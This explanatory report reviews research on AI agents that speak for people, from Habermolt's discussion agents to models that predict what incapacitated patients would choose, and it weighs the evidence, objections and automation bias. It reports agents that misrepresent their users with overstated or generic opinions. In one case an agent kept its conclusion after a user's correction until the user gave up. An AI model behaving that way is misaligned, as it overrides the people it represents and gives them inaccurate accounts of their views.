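Habermolt, a public website described in *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), lets people delegate the whole discussion to an AI agent. The agent interviews its user in a chat and saves what it learns in a text document, called a memory, that it uses in every discussion. At intervals set by the user, the agent looks through the open discussions and joins those for which the memory seems sufficient. There it writes a short opinion on the user's behalf and ranks the group statements that the agents have proposed, and it can also propose its own. The Schulze method then selects a winning statement from these rankings.

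Users can edit the memory, the opinion and the ranking at any time, and the site recalculates the result. Once a week, they receive an email about their agent's action that another model rates as most likely to misrepresent them. Because users create their own agents and can overrule them, the agents have a form of authorisation that a simulated patient lacks. But users may not know about most of the discussions their agents join.

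By May 2026 the site had hosted 140 discussions, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Low and colleagues checked whether the agents expressed individual views by measuring how similar in meaning the opinions within a discussion were (the highest possible score was 1). Average similarity was 0.745 when agents wrote from memory alone and 0.649 when they had first interviewed their users about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with "Technical safety governance is".

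The comparison uses 766 opinions from memory but only 33 that followed an interview, and users who complete an interview may differ from those who don't. More varied opinions are also not necessarily more accurate, because some users may really agree with each other. Still, agents that users ran on their own systems, probably with a range of models, produced opinions just as similar, at 0.747, which suggests that the similarity is not specific to one model.

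Agents with longer memories of their users wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more like everyone else's (memory length had a correlation of +0.15 with similarity). The digital-twin studies similarly found that the relevance of the data mattered more than its quantity. A patient's agent could have pages about his politics and family but nothing that indicates whether he could manage dialysis at home. Habermolt instructs agents to say they have no clear position in such cases, but this may not prevent them from giving a generic opinion.

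Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using the opinions from ten discussions. Two models rated each statement from 1 to 5 on how well it represented the users and how concrete it was. Habermolt's own method ranked highest for representativeness. In clear-cut comparisons with a plain summary, it won 62% of the time with the GPT judge and 93% with the Claude judge. But its statements were vague, scoring only 2.2 and 1.5 for concreteness, while those from a single prompt that demanded specifics scored 3.9 and 2.9.

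The researchers conclude that a statement cannot be both highly representative and highly concrete, but their two judges gave different results on how large the trade-off is. The GPT judge chose the specific statement over the plain summary in only 26% of comparisons. The Claude judge chose it in 87%, almost as often as it chose Habermolt's own statement. Nobody asked the users, who could have settled the matter. In the clinic's case, all ten patients would approve of a statement as vague as "patients' needs must come first", but the board would learn nothing from it.

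Agents can get their users' views wrong, so it matters whether users correct them. Of 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion on the site, only eight had ever revised one. This is weak evidence that the agents were accurate, because many users may never have looked at the opinions.

The few corrections users made show which problems to look for. Some users toned down claims that were stronger than their own views, for example by changing a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Others added considerations that the agent had left out. One objected to the expert prose and wrote, "I don't even know what this is saying." Another objected to the agent's argument for world government by citing the failure of Soviet central planning. The agent conceded that point in its rewrite but kept its conclusion, and the user gave up.

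Correcting the agent's memory affects what it writes from then on, but does not change opinions it has already submitted in similar discussions. The site also cannot distinguish an error by the agent from a change in the user's opinion.

With only ten patients, the board could avoid most of these problems by having each patient approve the opinion their agent wrote before it counts. This would take a few minutes per patient and would catch an agent that wrote about wages when the patient's problem was transport. It would not work for the shopkeeper, whose stroke has left him unable to say that his agent misrepresented him.

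## Can a model predict what an incapacitated patient would choose?

If the evening clinic closes, someone else has to choose the shopkeeper's next treatment. He might have left an advance directive, a document recording what treatment he would want if he lost the ability to decide. But most people never write one, and those who do often fail to anticipate the situation they end up in, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, a 2025 review of the arguments about prediction.

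Doctors and relatives then usually use one of two standards. Under substituted judgment, they try to choose what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) divides this into the factual question of what he would decide now if he were able to, and the moral claim that others ought to act on the answer. Under the best-interests standard, they choose whatever is best for the patient's overall well-being. Suppose the shopkeeper would live longest with dialysis at home, where his wife would run the machine, but he had always refused to let her nurse him. Home dialysis may be in his best interests, but substituted judgment rules it out. His preferences count under both standards, since hating his treatment would make him worse off, but only substituted judgment treats them as decisive.

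### How often relatives get it right

Substituted judgment depends on surrogates knowing what the patient would have chosen. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007) explains how researchers test this on people who can still answer. The researchers describe a hypothetical situation, such as a stroke that leaves the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine. The patient says whether they would want a given treatment, and the surrogate separately predicts the patient's answer.

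*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 predictions. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them for the role, or when the pair had already talked about treatment.

Random guessing on a yes-or-no question would be right half the time, and the average probably also includes many cases where the answer was easy to guess. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) say in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* that surrogates do only slightly better than chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically better, which is when a family most needs to know what the patient wanted. More than 90% of the reviewed scenarios concerned treatment that would save or prolong life,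 so 68% is a poor guide to how well the shopkeeper's wife could choose between dialysis in a daytime unit and dialysis at home.

Some relatives go by the patient's best interests rather than trying to predict what the patient would choose. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for incapacitated patients. Five would not use a prediction tool for this reason, while the other 21 liked the idea.

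### From group statistics to a model of one patient

The tool they were discussing was the patient preference predictor (PPP). *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea to 2007, though the source usually cited is the formal proposal Annette Rid and David Wendler published in 2014. Researchers would ask a large sample of the population what treatment they would want in various medical situations. They would also record characteristics that tend to go with these preferences, such as age, education and religion, and could add people's values and experience of illness. A statistical model would then learn which characteristics go with which choices.

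Staff would enter the shopkeeper's details and receive an estimate, for example that 70% of similar men would continue dialysis after a severe stroke. This would work even for a patient who had left no record of his views.

Critics object to the PPP because it can produce an answer without using anything the patient thought or said. Earp and colleagues therefore proposed the personalised patient preference predictor (P4), a language model fine-tuned on material by or about one patient. They list several kinds of material that developers could combine. The examples in the table are invented.

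| Material | What it might add in the shopkeeper's case |
|---|---|
| Emails, posts, medical records and transcribed talks with doctors | A message to his brother about a friend who went on dialysis |
| His answers, while well, to questions about treatment | "I would stop if I no longer recognised my wife" |
| A series of choices between imaginary treatments | A habit of accepting a shorter life in return for fewer hospital visits |
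| Answers from relatives and friends, usually after he loses capacity | His daughter's account of how he spoke about his own father's last year |
| Any of these, added to a model already trained on population data | The choices of similar people, where his own material has gaps |

To build a P4, developers would first obtain permission, ideally from the patient in advance, and leave out any data he did not want them to use. They would then fine-tune a model on the rest. They could give his medical questionnaire more influence than his shopping history by repeating the training on it more often. The model could run on the hospital's own computers, so that his emails would not leave the hospital.

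The family and doctors would then describe the decision and ask the model which treatment he would choose, how he would want others to make the decision, and how certain he would be about each. The philosopher Sharadin objects that a query's politeness or choice of words can change the answer, which makes it hard to know which output counts as the prediction. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, reply that developers could test different wordings systematically and combine the answers to several of them.

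A P4 and a PPP could make different predictions about the same patient. The 2024 proposal opens with S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. Her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want to continue tube feeding. A PPP might predict that most young women like her would refuse it, while a P4 trained on her own writing might predict that she would want it. Earp and colleagues argue that a PPP is reliable only for people close to the average of their group, and that a P4 would not have this limit.

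In 2024, Earp and colleagues had only indirect evidence that a model could predict what an incapacitated patient would choose. Language models fine-tuned on philosophers' published work had imitated their style and arguments, and other models had predicted people's film ratings. Earp and colleagues admit that it is "no small leap" from film ratings to life-or-death decisions.

### What the tests have shown

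As of April 2026, Earp and colleagues were still developing a detailed prototype and had not formally tested one, so nobody knows how accurate a P4 would be for real patients. Other researchers have tested methods that resemble parts of it.

The closest test used conventional machine learning rather than a language model. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of health and ageing, who had said whether they would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The researchers trained three models to predict the answer. One used demographic facts, another used information likely to be in a hospital record, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. They trained each model on four fifths of the participants and tested it on the remaining fifth,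 repeating the process with a different fifth until every participant had been in a test group.

The best accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models did better than the participants' own partners. This comparison is sounder than one with the 68% from the 2006 review, because the partners were predicting the same people's answers to the same question, but it covers only that question. How good a score 70.6% is also depends on how the answers were split. If 65% of the participants had wanted resuscitation, predicting "yes" for everyone would have been 65% accurate.

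Language models have reached similar accuracy on artificial patients. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, Gonzalez, Reed and Ozdemir created 50 artificial patients from real people's choices about cancer care. Each made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. GPT-4 received some of a patient's choices and predicted others. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, which appears to continue the project, reports that GPT-4's average accuracy was about 70%. In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample choices to 64% with ten, then levelled off.

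These patients may have been too alike for a good test. In a follow-up, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues note that the 70% came from data with homogeneous preferences, and that it was still unclear whether models could predict the choices of patients whose preferences differ. If everyone values survival and cost in much the same way, a model can score well by learning the typical trade-off, without telling one patient from another.

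Language models did worse at predicting real people's moral choices. *Who Gets the Kidney?* describes a test in which language models received 20 of a person's decisions about which patient should get a donor kidney, then predicted that person's other decisions. The examples improved the predictions little or not at all. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions was right 82% of the time when people had to choose, and 76% when they could also be undecided. So the examples contained enough information about the person, but the language models failed to use it. This gives some support to fine-tuning, which the P4 would rely on and this test did not try. It also suggests that a much simpler model might predict a well-defined choice better.

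*Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations* (Nolan, Balch and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models give suitable advice when they are given a patient's values. It used scenarios about 50 imaginary patients who needed urgent treatment and could not decide for themselves. Each patient had five profiles of their values, in formats ranging from numerical rankings to short narratives. The models correctly identified the treatment under consideration in 44 of the 50 scenarios. Three experts rated the recommendations, on average, 3.92 out of 5 for medical plausibility and 3.58 for reflecting the patient's values. The short narratives worked best. Because the patients were imaginary, the experts could judge whether a recommendation suited the profile but not whether it matched a real patient's choice.

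Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, measured how much a stated preference changes a recommendation. Basu took two cases from care notes, one about a cancer patient and one about a patient with chest discomfort, and added a sentence such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life". There were 12 such statements and a version with none. Four models recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive it was, from 1 (most conservative) to 5. The sensitivity to a statement was

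sensitivity = |a(statement) − a(none)| ÷ 4

where a is the aggressiveness rating and 4 is the distance between the ends of the scale.

| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Average sensitivity | Shifts in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 0.27 | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.18 | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.16 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.13 | 63% |

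When a patient's preference was stated, the answer always acknowledged it, but the ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. When Basu told GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before reasoning, its sensitivity on the heart case fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. Scoring each treatment against the values raised the share of shifts in the expected direction from 50% to 63%, but the gain could be due to chance. A family therefore cannot assume that a recommendation reflects a patient's values just because it mentions them.

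The size of this gap is uncertain because Basu used two cases, ran each version once, and had the models rate their own recommendations. The formula also limits how responsive some models can appear. A model that starts at 2 can become only one point more conservative, so its sensitivity to a cautious patient cannot exceed 0.25. In some cases, the medical facts may leave little room for the patient's preferences.

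The ratings made without a stated patient preference matter more for the shopkeeper. In those ratings, GPT-5.2's recommendations were 1.5 points more aggressive than Claude's or Gemini's. If the shopkeeper's own material contains nothing about dialysis, the hospital's choice of model could influence whether the output favours continuing it.

Earp and colleagues see more promise in the digital twins that other researchers built from two-hour interviews. They suggest a longer interview about medical values, and write that something like the twins' 85% accuracy would be much better than most human surrogates achieve. But the 85% is normalised, meaning that the twins' raw accuracy was divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers. The surrogates' 68% is the raw share of predictions that were correct. If patients repeated their own answers 80% of the time, the surrogates' normalised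 accuracy would also be 85% (68 ÷ 80).

### Objections and replies

Some critics would reject even an accurate PPP. They argue that respecting a patient's autonomy means deciding for the reasons he would have used, and his age and religion are not his reasons for accepting or refusing dialysis. One can reply that a characteristic may help predict a choice without causing it, as a postcode may help predict a vote. The objection is also weakest when a patient has no relatives and left no other evidence of his wishes, since the alternative is to decide without considering what he would probably want. Earp and colleagues offer the P4 as a further answer because its predictions would draw on what the patient himself wrote and did.

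Using personal data raises a separate problem. The philosopher Mainz argues that people can have strong preferences about how others infer their wishes. The shopkeeper might not mind his wife guessing what he would want, but object to a program reading his messages. Earp and colleagues would make the tool voluntary and let patients exclude any source, which protects people who decide in advance. For patients who never considered the question, the 2024 proposal lists several options, including asking the family for consent and using only public material, without recommending one.

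A prediction can also be right without capturing the patient's reasons. Starke and Jox, who later helped to build the Swiss predictor, argued that respecting a patient requires understanding the reasons for his preferences, and that this understanding comes from a shared life and history. Earp and colleagues reply that nobody demands this of relatives. If a grandfather has said he would refuse treatment in a coma with little chance of recovery, the family can honour his wish without knowing his reasons. They add that a P4 could offer reasons for people to check. For example, it might cite an email the patient once sent to a man whose father could no longer communicate after a stroke, in which the patient wrote that he would never want to be kept alive like that.

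The reply works when the patient's wish clearly covers the situation, but less well when circumstances have changed. Suppose the shopkeeper once said he would never dialyse at home because the machine would take up the shop's stockroom, and he has since sold the shop. A relative who knew the reason would set the remark aside, but an accurate record of the preference without the reason would be misleading. If a model generates a reason, that needs checking too, since it may be a plausible justification that played no part in the model's prediction.

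Many critics distrust online data because people often use social media to present themselves as they want to be seen. A man who posts cheerful pictures from the dialysis ward may be close to giving up on treatment. Earp and colleagues answer that a P4 need not use social media, and that some people express themselves more honestly online than in person. They also point out that people filling in an advance directive may try to look devout or devoted to their family. No source is free of the problem, but some may still be better than others. For a decision about dialysis, a questionnaire on the subject at least provides directly relevant answers.

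Starke and Jox also warned that a fine-tuned model could fall back on the views most common in its original training text, even if the patient held the opposite view. Earp and colleagues call this a technical problem. Developers can adjust how strongly the patient's material shapes the output by changing how many of the model's layers they update and how many times they repeat the training. Earp and colleagues also quote another commentator, Meier, who suggests building the models to see how they perform.

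The evidence so far gives some reason to worry. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could answer personality questionnaires as particular people would. In many set-ups, the answers stayed close to the population average, and low average error often hid this because most people are near the average. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but only for some traits. More training on a patient's emails could make the output sound more like him, but it cannot supply an opinion about dialysis that the emails never contained. Researchers should report accuracy separately for patients with unusual views to detect this problem.

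No one can check a prediction with a patient while he is incapacitated, and if he recovers, his illness may have changed what he wants. Earp and colleagues answer that the same is true of every method, including a relative's judgment. They propose comparing all the methods on hypothetical scenarios and studying people who are close to losing capacity. Researchers could make predictions from older data and compare them with what these people say shortly before they lose capacity and, if they recover, afterwards. This would be a more realistic test than asking healthy people to imagine being ill.

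It is unclear which predictions such a test should score as correct. The philosopher Schwan asks whether a P4 should predict the choice a patient would actually make or the one that best fits his values. Earp and colleagues favour the choice that fits his values, and would not want a P4 to reproduce a patient's refusal of an intravenous medicine if he refused only because of a morbid fear of needles. But the usual tests compare predictions with what people say they would choose. They would mark a P4 wrong for correctly discounting the fear, and could not easily distinguish it from one that wrongly attributed a sincere refusal to fear.

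The critics and defenders also disagree about how accurate a P4 would have to be. In 2024 Earp and colleagues wrote that it need only be somewhat better than surrogates. Biller-Andorno and other critics reply that it should be demonstrably better if families are to use it to question a surrogate or settle a dispute. The 2026 defence accepts that the case is strongest if a P4 greatly improves accuracy, but argues that an equally accurate one could still help patients who have nobody to speak for them. That seems right, but for S, whose husband and parents disagree, it would add a third opinion no more reliable than theirs.

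Another critic, Mertes, would rather spend the money on advance directives. Earp and colleagues reply that decades of campaigns for them have had limited success, and cite a review that found no evidence that advance care planning influences end-of-life decisions. Critics have also suggested combining the two approaches by having a P4 draft an advance directive that the patient corrects while he is still well. This would also meet the objection about checking, since the patient could reject a wrong prediction before anyone used it. The patient has to be well enough to make corrections, so this could help the bus driver but not the shopkeeper.

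### Finding the patient's words instead of predicting them

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (May 2026), the philosopher Beatrice Marchegiani argues that using a model fine-tuned on a patient's data (a P4) is the wrong approach altogether. If the data contain evidence of what the patient would want in this situation, the P4 is unnecessary, because his family could read that evidence themselves. If the data contain no such evidence, the P4 is unhelpful, because it will still produce an answer, filling the gap with patterns from its general training.

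Besides being simpler, reading the evidence directly preserves the circumstances in which the patient wrote something. Fine-tuning loses them because it blends his words into the model's parameters. The shopkeeper may have written "just switch me off" as a joke to a friend in 2009, or in earnest to his wife last year. His family would treat the joke very differently from the earnest message, but nobody could tell from a P4's output which one had influenced it.

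Marchegiani gives a deliberately silly example of what happens when the evidence is missing. If the training text links ordering Chinese food and watching horror films with refusing life support, a P4 could predict refusal from a patient's takeaway orders and viewing history. Even if correct, the prediction would rest on what other people tend to want, which is the feature of the PPP that the P4 was supposed to avoid. The P4 could also be more misleading than a PPP, because a PPP is known to use group statistics, while a P4 answers in the patient's style and is presented as based on his own data.

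Marchegiani proposes a patient preference retriever instead. It would search the patient's messages and records by meaning, so that a query about dialysis could also find a remark about "being hooked up to that thing". It would return the patient's exact words with the date, source and context, sorted into evidence for and against the treatment. The relatives and doctors would then decide how much weight to give each passage. If the search found nothing relevant, they would know they had to rely on something else.

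The dilemma is strongest when a patient has left either a clear statement about the treatment or no evidence at all. Much of the evidence about a real person lies in between. The shopkeeper may never have mentioned dialysis at home, but have complained for years about depending on others, worked through two illnesses and turned down a carer for his father. None of these facts settles the matter alone, but together they are some evidence of what he would choose. Earp and colleagues expect a P4 to infer such underlying values from everything a person has written. A retriever could show the family all these passages, but the family would still have to weigh them, and relatives do not have a good record of predicting patients' choices.

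To test which approach works better, researchers could ask people who can still make their own decisions what they would choose. Their relatives would then predict the answers, with either the retrieved passages, a P4's prediction or neither. If the passages raised the relatives' accuracy as much as the prediction did, there would be little reason to build a P4. The researchers should also repeat the test after deleting every direct statement about the treatment. If the P4 still predicted well, and more accurately than a PPP, that would show that Marchegiani's dilemma leaves out a useful kind of evidence.

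A retriever would have faults too. It could miss the one message that mattered, and relatives would have no way to notice. It could also present a joke as evidence for refusing treatment, but relatives could correct that mistake by reading the passage.

### Children who have not yet formed their adult preferences

Adults who lose the capacity to make their own decisions had settled preferences beforehand, which others can try to reconstruct. Many children have never had this capacity, so a substituted judgment can't be based on an earlier autonomous choice. Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp consider the P5, a paediatric version of the P4 that would predict what a child will later think of a decision.

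They discuss Hannah, a 12-year-old who refuses a heart transplant. She has been ill since she was four, and doctors expect her to die within months without the operation. Her case resembles that of Hannah Jones, a British girl whose refusal attracted wide attention in 2008. Jones later changed her mind and had the transplant, and at 18 she said she was glad.

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that such a prediction could help doctors judge what is in the child's best interests. Doctors would have one reason to respect a child's decision if they could be confident she would go on endorsing it, and one reason to resist it if she would probably regret it. Wilkinson and colleagues think a P5 would be most useful for children who have some ability to decide but not full capacity. For older adolescents who do have capacity, their present wishes matter most, and some philosophers hold that young people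 have a right to make choices they will regret.

A P5 would be technically harder to build than a P4 for adults, because it has to predict how preferences will develop rather than reconstruct ones that once existed. Wilkinson and colleagues draw on a proposed "digital life model", which would combine a person's current values with evidence about how similar people's views changed in comparable situations. Someone would also have to decide which future view counts, since Hannah might see the decision differently at 18 and at 40.

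The treatment can itself affect what the child later thinks of it. A teenager who has an operation may come to approve of it because she has built her life around the result, and might have been equally content without it. If Hannah dies without the transplant, there will be no adult Hannah to approve of her refusal or regret it. Every adult Hannah that a P5 could plausibly simulate would have had the operation and survived, so the predictions would tend to favour treatment whatever she wants now.

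## What should humans do when a model speaks for a patient?

Suppose a model predicts that the shopkeeper would choose dialysis at home. His wife thinks he would refuse, because he never let her nurse him. Proponents of such models want to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person takes part before anyone acts on the output, but the phrase doesn't specify what that person does. The shopkeeper's wife might weigh the prediction against what she knows of him from decades of marriage, or a doctor might just sign a form that the model has filled in.

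| Arrangement | The shopkeeper's case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model informs the surrogate | His wife reads the prediction, then decides | She may adopt it without weighing it |
| The model checks a decision | She decides first, and the doctor raises any mismatch | A mismatch may only make her doubt herself |
| The model settles a dispute | His wife and daughter disagree, and the prediction decides | Neither has to persuade the other |
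| The model is the only source | He has no family, and the doctors rely on the prediction | Nobody who knew him can spot a mistake |
| The patient reviews the prediction in advance | Before his stroke, he corrects a draft directive | He may approve a draft he has not thought about |

These arrangements also differ in how hard it is to overrule the model. Rid and Wendler, who proposed the patient preference predictor, described three levels, which *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* summarises. A prediction could be an aid to discussion, a weak default that doctors follow unless the surrogate objects, or a strong default that they follow unless there is a compelling reason to think it contradicts the patient's values.

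### What it means when the surrogate and the model agree

Suppose there are only two options, and that the wife is right 68% of the time and the model 71%. Relatives averaged 68% in earlier research, and 71% is close to the best result of the Swiss resuscitation predictor. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so knowing that one is wrong doesn't help predict whether the other is.

In 1,000 such cases, both would be right in 483 (0.68 × 0.71) and both wrong in 93 (0.32 × 0.29). With two options, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 576 cases, or 58%. The chance that an agreed answer is right is

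483 ÷ (483 + 93) ≈ 84%

The model and the wife disagree in the other 424 cases. The model is right in 227 of them, or just 54%, and the wife is right in 197.

So the wife has good reason to be more confident when the model's prediction matches hers, but little reason to prefer the model's when they differ. A strong default would be hard to defend at this level of accuracy, because she would need a compelling reason to overrule something barely better than a coin toss. If the model were right 85% of the time, it would be right in 73% of the disagreements, and the case for deferring to it would be much stronger.

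The model could be more useful for settling a dispute between two relatives. If the wife and daughter are equally accurate but disagree, their opinions cancel out, and the one whose answer matches the model's is right 71% of the time. But relatives probably disagree most when the patient's wishes are hard to guess, and the model may also be less accurate in those cases.

There is reason to doubt that models and relatives make errors independently. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, relatives predicted patients' treatment preferences correctly 68% of the time overall and 78% of the time on a set of mostly easier scenarios. A simple rule based on American public opinion also scored 78% on the easier set. If models also do worse on the harder scenarios, many of their errors will involve the same patients as the relatives' errors. A model trained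 partly on a wife's account of her husband could also copy her mistakes.

People may also change their answers once they see the model's. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) had 15 people in Singapore train a GPT-4o agent to act as their own proxy. Participants stated their values, decided whether they would want resuscitation in five scenarios, and then saw the agent's recommendation. The headline result is that participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (87%), but its recommendation matched their first choice in only 56 (75%). In nine of the other 19 cases, they sided with the agent against their first choice.

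The participants may have had good reasons to change their minds, and they were deciding for themselves. But suppose a surrogate defers to the model just as often, in about half of disagreements, without being able to tell when it is right. The table compares this deference with shared errors.

| | Independent errors | Both wrong in 20% of cases | Independent errors, but the surrogate gives way half the time |
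|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | 58% | 79% | 79% |
| Right when they agree | 84% | 75% | 76% |
| Model right when they disagree | 54% | 57% | 54% |
| Surrogate's final answer right | 68% | 68% | 69.5% |

The wife and the model agree more often in the last two columns than in the first. A doctor might find this reassuring, but each agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. If the wife always deferred to the prediction, her answer would match it every time, and both would be right 71% of the time. The hospital can reduce her deference by having her write down her answer and her reasons before she sees the prediction.

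### Do people know when to overrule a model?

If the wife could always tell which of the two was right, she would be wrong only when both were, and her accuracy would rise to 91%. How much the model helps her therefore depends mostly on how well she judges when to trust it. Research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it, suggests that even experts find this difficult.

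The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong, so 70% were right, about the same rate as for the model in the example. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

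A surrogate may be more likely than a radiologist to defer to a model, because a radiologist can look at the mammogram again, while a wife deciding for her husband cannot ask him. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more when an output is harder to check, and explanations do not reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Language models may make this worse by giving fluent reasons. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which doctors who used a language model showed automation bias in their diagnoses, relying on the model even when it was wrong.

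People do not always defer, however. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, researchers looked for signs that doctors were adopting a chatbot's assessments. The notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help were almost indistinguishable from those of doctors who did not. These doctors could question and examine their patients, which may have made them less likely to defer. None of these experiments tested relatives deciding for a patient, so it is uncertain how much relatives would defer.

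### Surrogates' distress and their own values

Families often suffer after these decisions. *Anxiety, depression and distress in family members*, a meta-analysis, estimates that 38% of relatives have clinically meaningful anxiety three months after a patient's critical care. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* cites research in which a third of relatives in intensive care units had symptoms of post-traumatic stress, as did nearly 82% of those who had made end-of-life decisions. *Relationship between decision regret, anxiety, and depression in surrogate decision-makers* reports that rates of regret among surrogates in intensive care are as high as 73% in some research, and lists not knowing the patient's preferences among the causes.

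This is the main reason to expect a predictor to help, but other kinds of help have had disappointing results. *The effect of shared decision-making for critically ill patients*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that involving families more closely in decisions had no significant effect on their depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress. A predictor might do better because it addresses the uncertainty directly, but it would reassure only families whose judgment matched its prediction. In the example with independent errors, it would contradict 42% of families, including many who had felt sure and had been protected from distress by their confidence.

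Surrogates also bring their own values to the decision. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships to make hypothetical end-of-life decisions. Participants predicted that their partner would make much the same choices as they would themselves. But they were more willing to accept a life-saving treatment that could reduce quality of life when choosing for their partner than for themselves.

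Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) reports a larger experiment. Nearly 6,000 people read about an unconscious 85-year-old. They favoured life-sustaining treatment in 39.8% of cases when the patient had normal cognition and in 21.5% when the patient had dementia. Even when the patient had left a directive requesting treatment, dementia lowered support by 18.6 percentage points. Participants who would want such treatment themselves were more likely to recommend it. An earlier version, *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?*, found that respondents also chose unwanted life-extending treatment for patients without dementia.

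A prediction could help the shopkeeper's wife notice that she was choosing what she would want for herself, but it might not change her decision. If people set aside a patient's written request, they can also set aside a model's guess.

### Would a predictor help families or undermine them?

Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, doubt that a model would help families decide for a patient. They imagine Ms. P, a mother on a ventilator whose kidneys are failing. Her family believes that dialysis would not benefit her, but a model recommends it based on Facebook posts from three years earlier. The family must work out whether those posts apply to a situation she never foresaw. They may also have seen her decline since then while she kept up a happy face for her friends. Blumenthal-Barby and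 colleagues worry that families and doctors will treat the output as decisive because it offers a direct answer to a painful question.

Others object that relatives who disagree with the model will have to prove their case, or that doctors will use its output to push them aside. Earp and colleagues replied in 2026 that using the model would be optional and that families should receive counselling on how it works. They point out that doctors already expect relatives to give reasons when they disagree about treatment. Disagreeing with the model might also prompt a surrogate to ask whether money or their own emotional needs were influencing them. A prediction could support someone who has always deferred to an authoritarian parent and must now make decisions for that parent. Earp and colleagues accept that disagreeing with the model could cause stress, and want researchers to test this.

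The reply about giving reasons is only partly convincing. The wife can question a doctor about a disagreement, but she cannot easily find out which of her husband's messages led a fine-tuned model to its answer. Making the tool optional helps if she declines before anyone runs it, but she can't make the doctor forget a prediction he has already seen. Earp and colleagues also make an exception to the family's choice, saying the tool should be used by default if the patient is known to have wanted it. The wife would then have to argue against using the tool as well as against its answer.

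How a hospital presents the output also matters. Marchegiani warns that a model trained on a patient's messages might produce a plea in his style, such as "Please keep me alive, I'm scared of dying." His family could find this deeply distressing, and might believe it because it sounded like him. A hospital could avoid this by having the system report its prediction in neutral, third-person language.

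### What patients want

Patients seem to like the idea of a predictor. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* cites a survey of 1,169 people who imagined losing capacity in a car accident. Of these, 78.9% would want doctors to use one, and 15.2% would not.

Patients don't seem to want AI to take over medical decisions. In *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, 20 members of American patient and family councils rated AI making treatment decisions alone at 1.38 out of 5. In *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, 71% of respondents thought the doctor should be responsible for decisions involving AI, and 9% disagreed. About half (48%) thought AI should check doctors' judgment.

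Patients and surrogates may disagree about who should decide whether to use a predictor. Most of the 26 surrogates in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* thought the choice should be theirs, because they carry the responsibility. Earlier research found that most patients would prefer the more accurate method, even if it is more stressful for their family.

But patients care about more than accuracy. *How Important Is 'Accuracy' of Surrogate Decision-Making for Research Participation?* found that many people would let a surrogate go against their stated wishes. Among participants who had attended a group deliberation session, 71% would allow this even for a risky gene-transfer study. Consenting to research differs from consenting to treatment, however. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* reports that in some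 studies, most older Korean and Japanese adults preferred to leave medical decisions to their family.

The shopkeeper might therefore want his wife to decide even if she often guesses wrong. A model that predicts only his choice of treatment would miss this preference. While patients are well, doctors should ask them who should decide, whether that person may use a model, and what should happen if its prediction differs from that person's judgment.

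### Patients with nobody to speak for them

The American Geriatrics Society's *Making Medical Treatment Decisions for Unrepresented Older Adults* (2024) applies "unrepresented" to people who lack the capacity to make medical decisions and have no recognised surrogate. Some philosophers have proposed giving an algorithm the authority to decide for patients who have no legally authorised surrogate.

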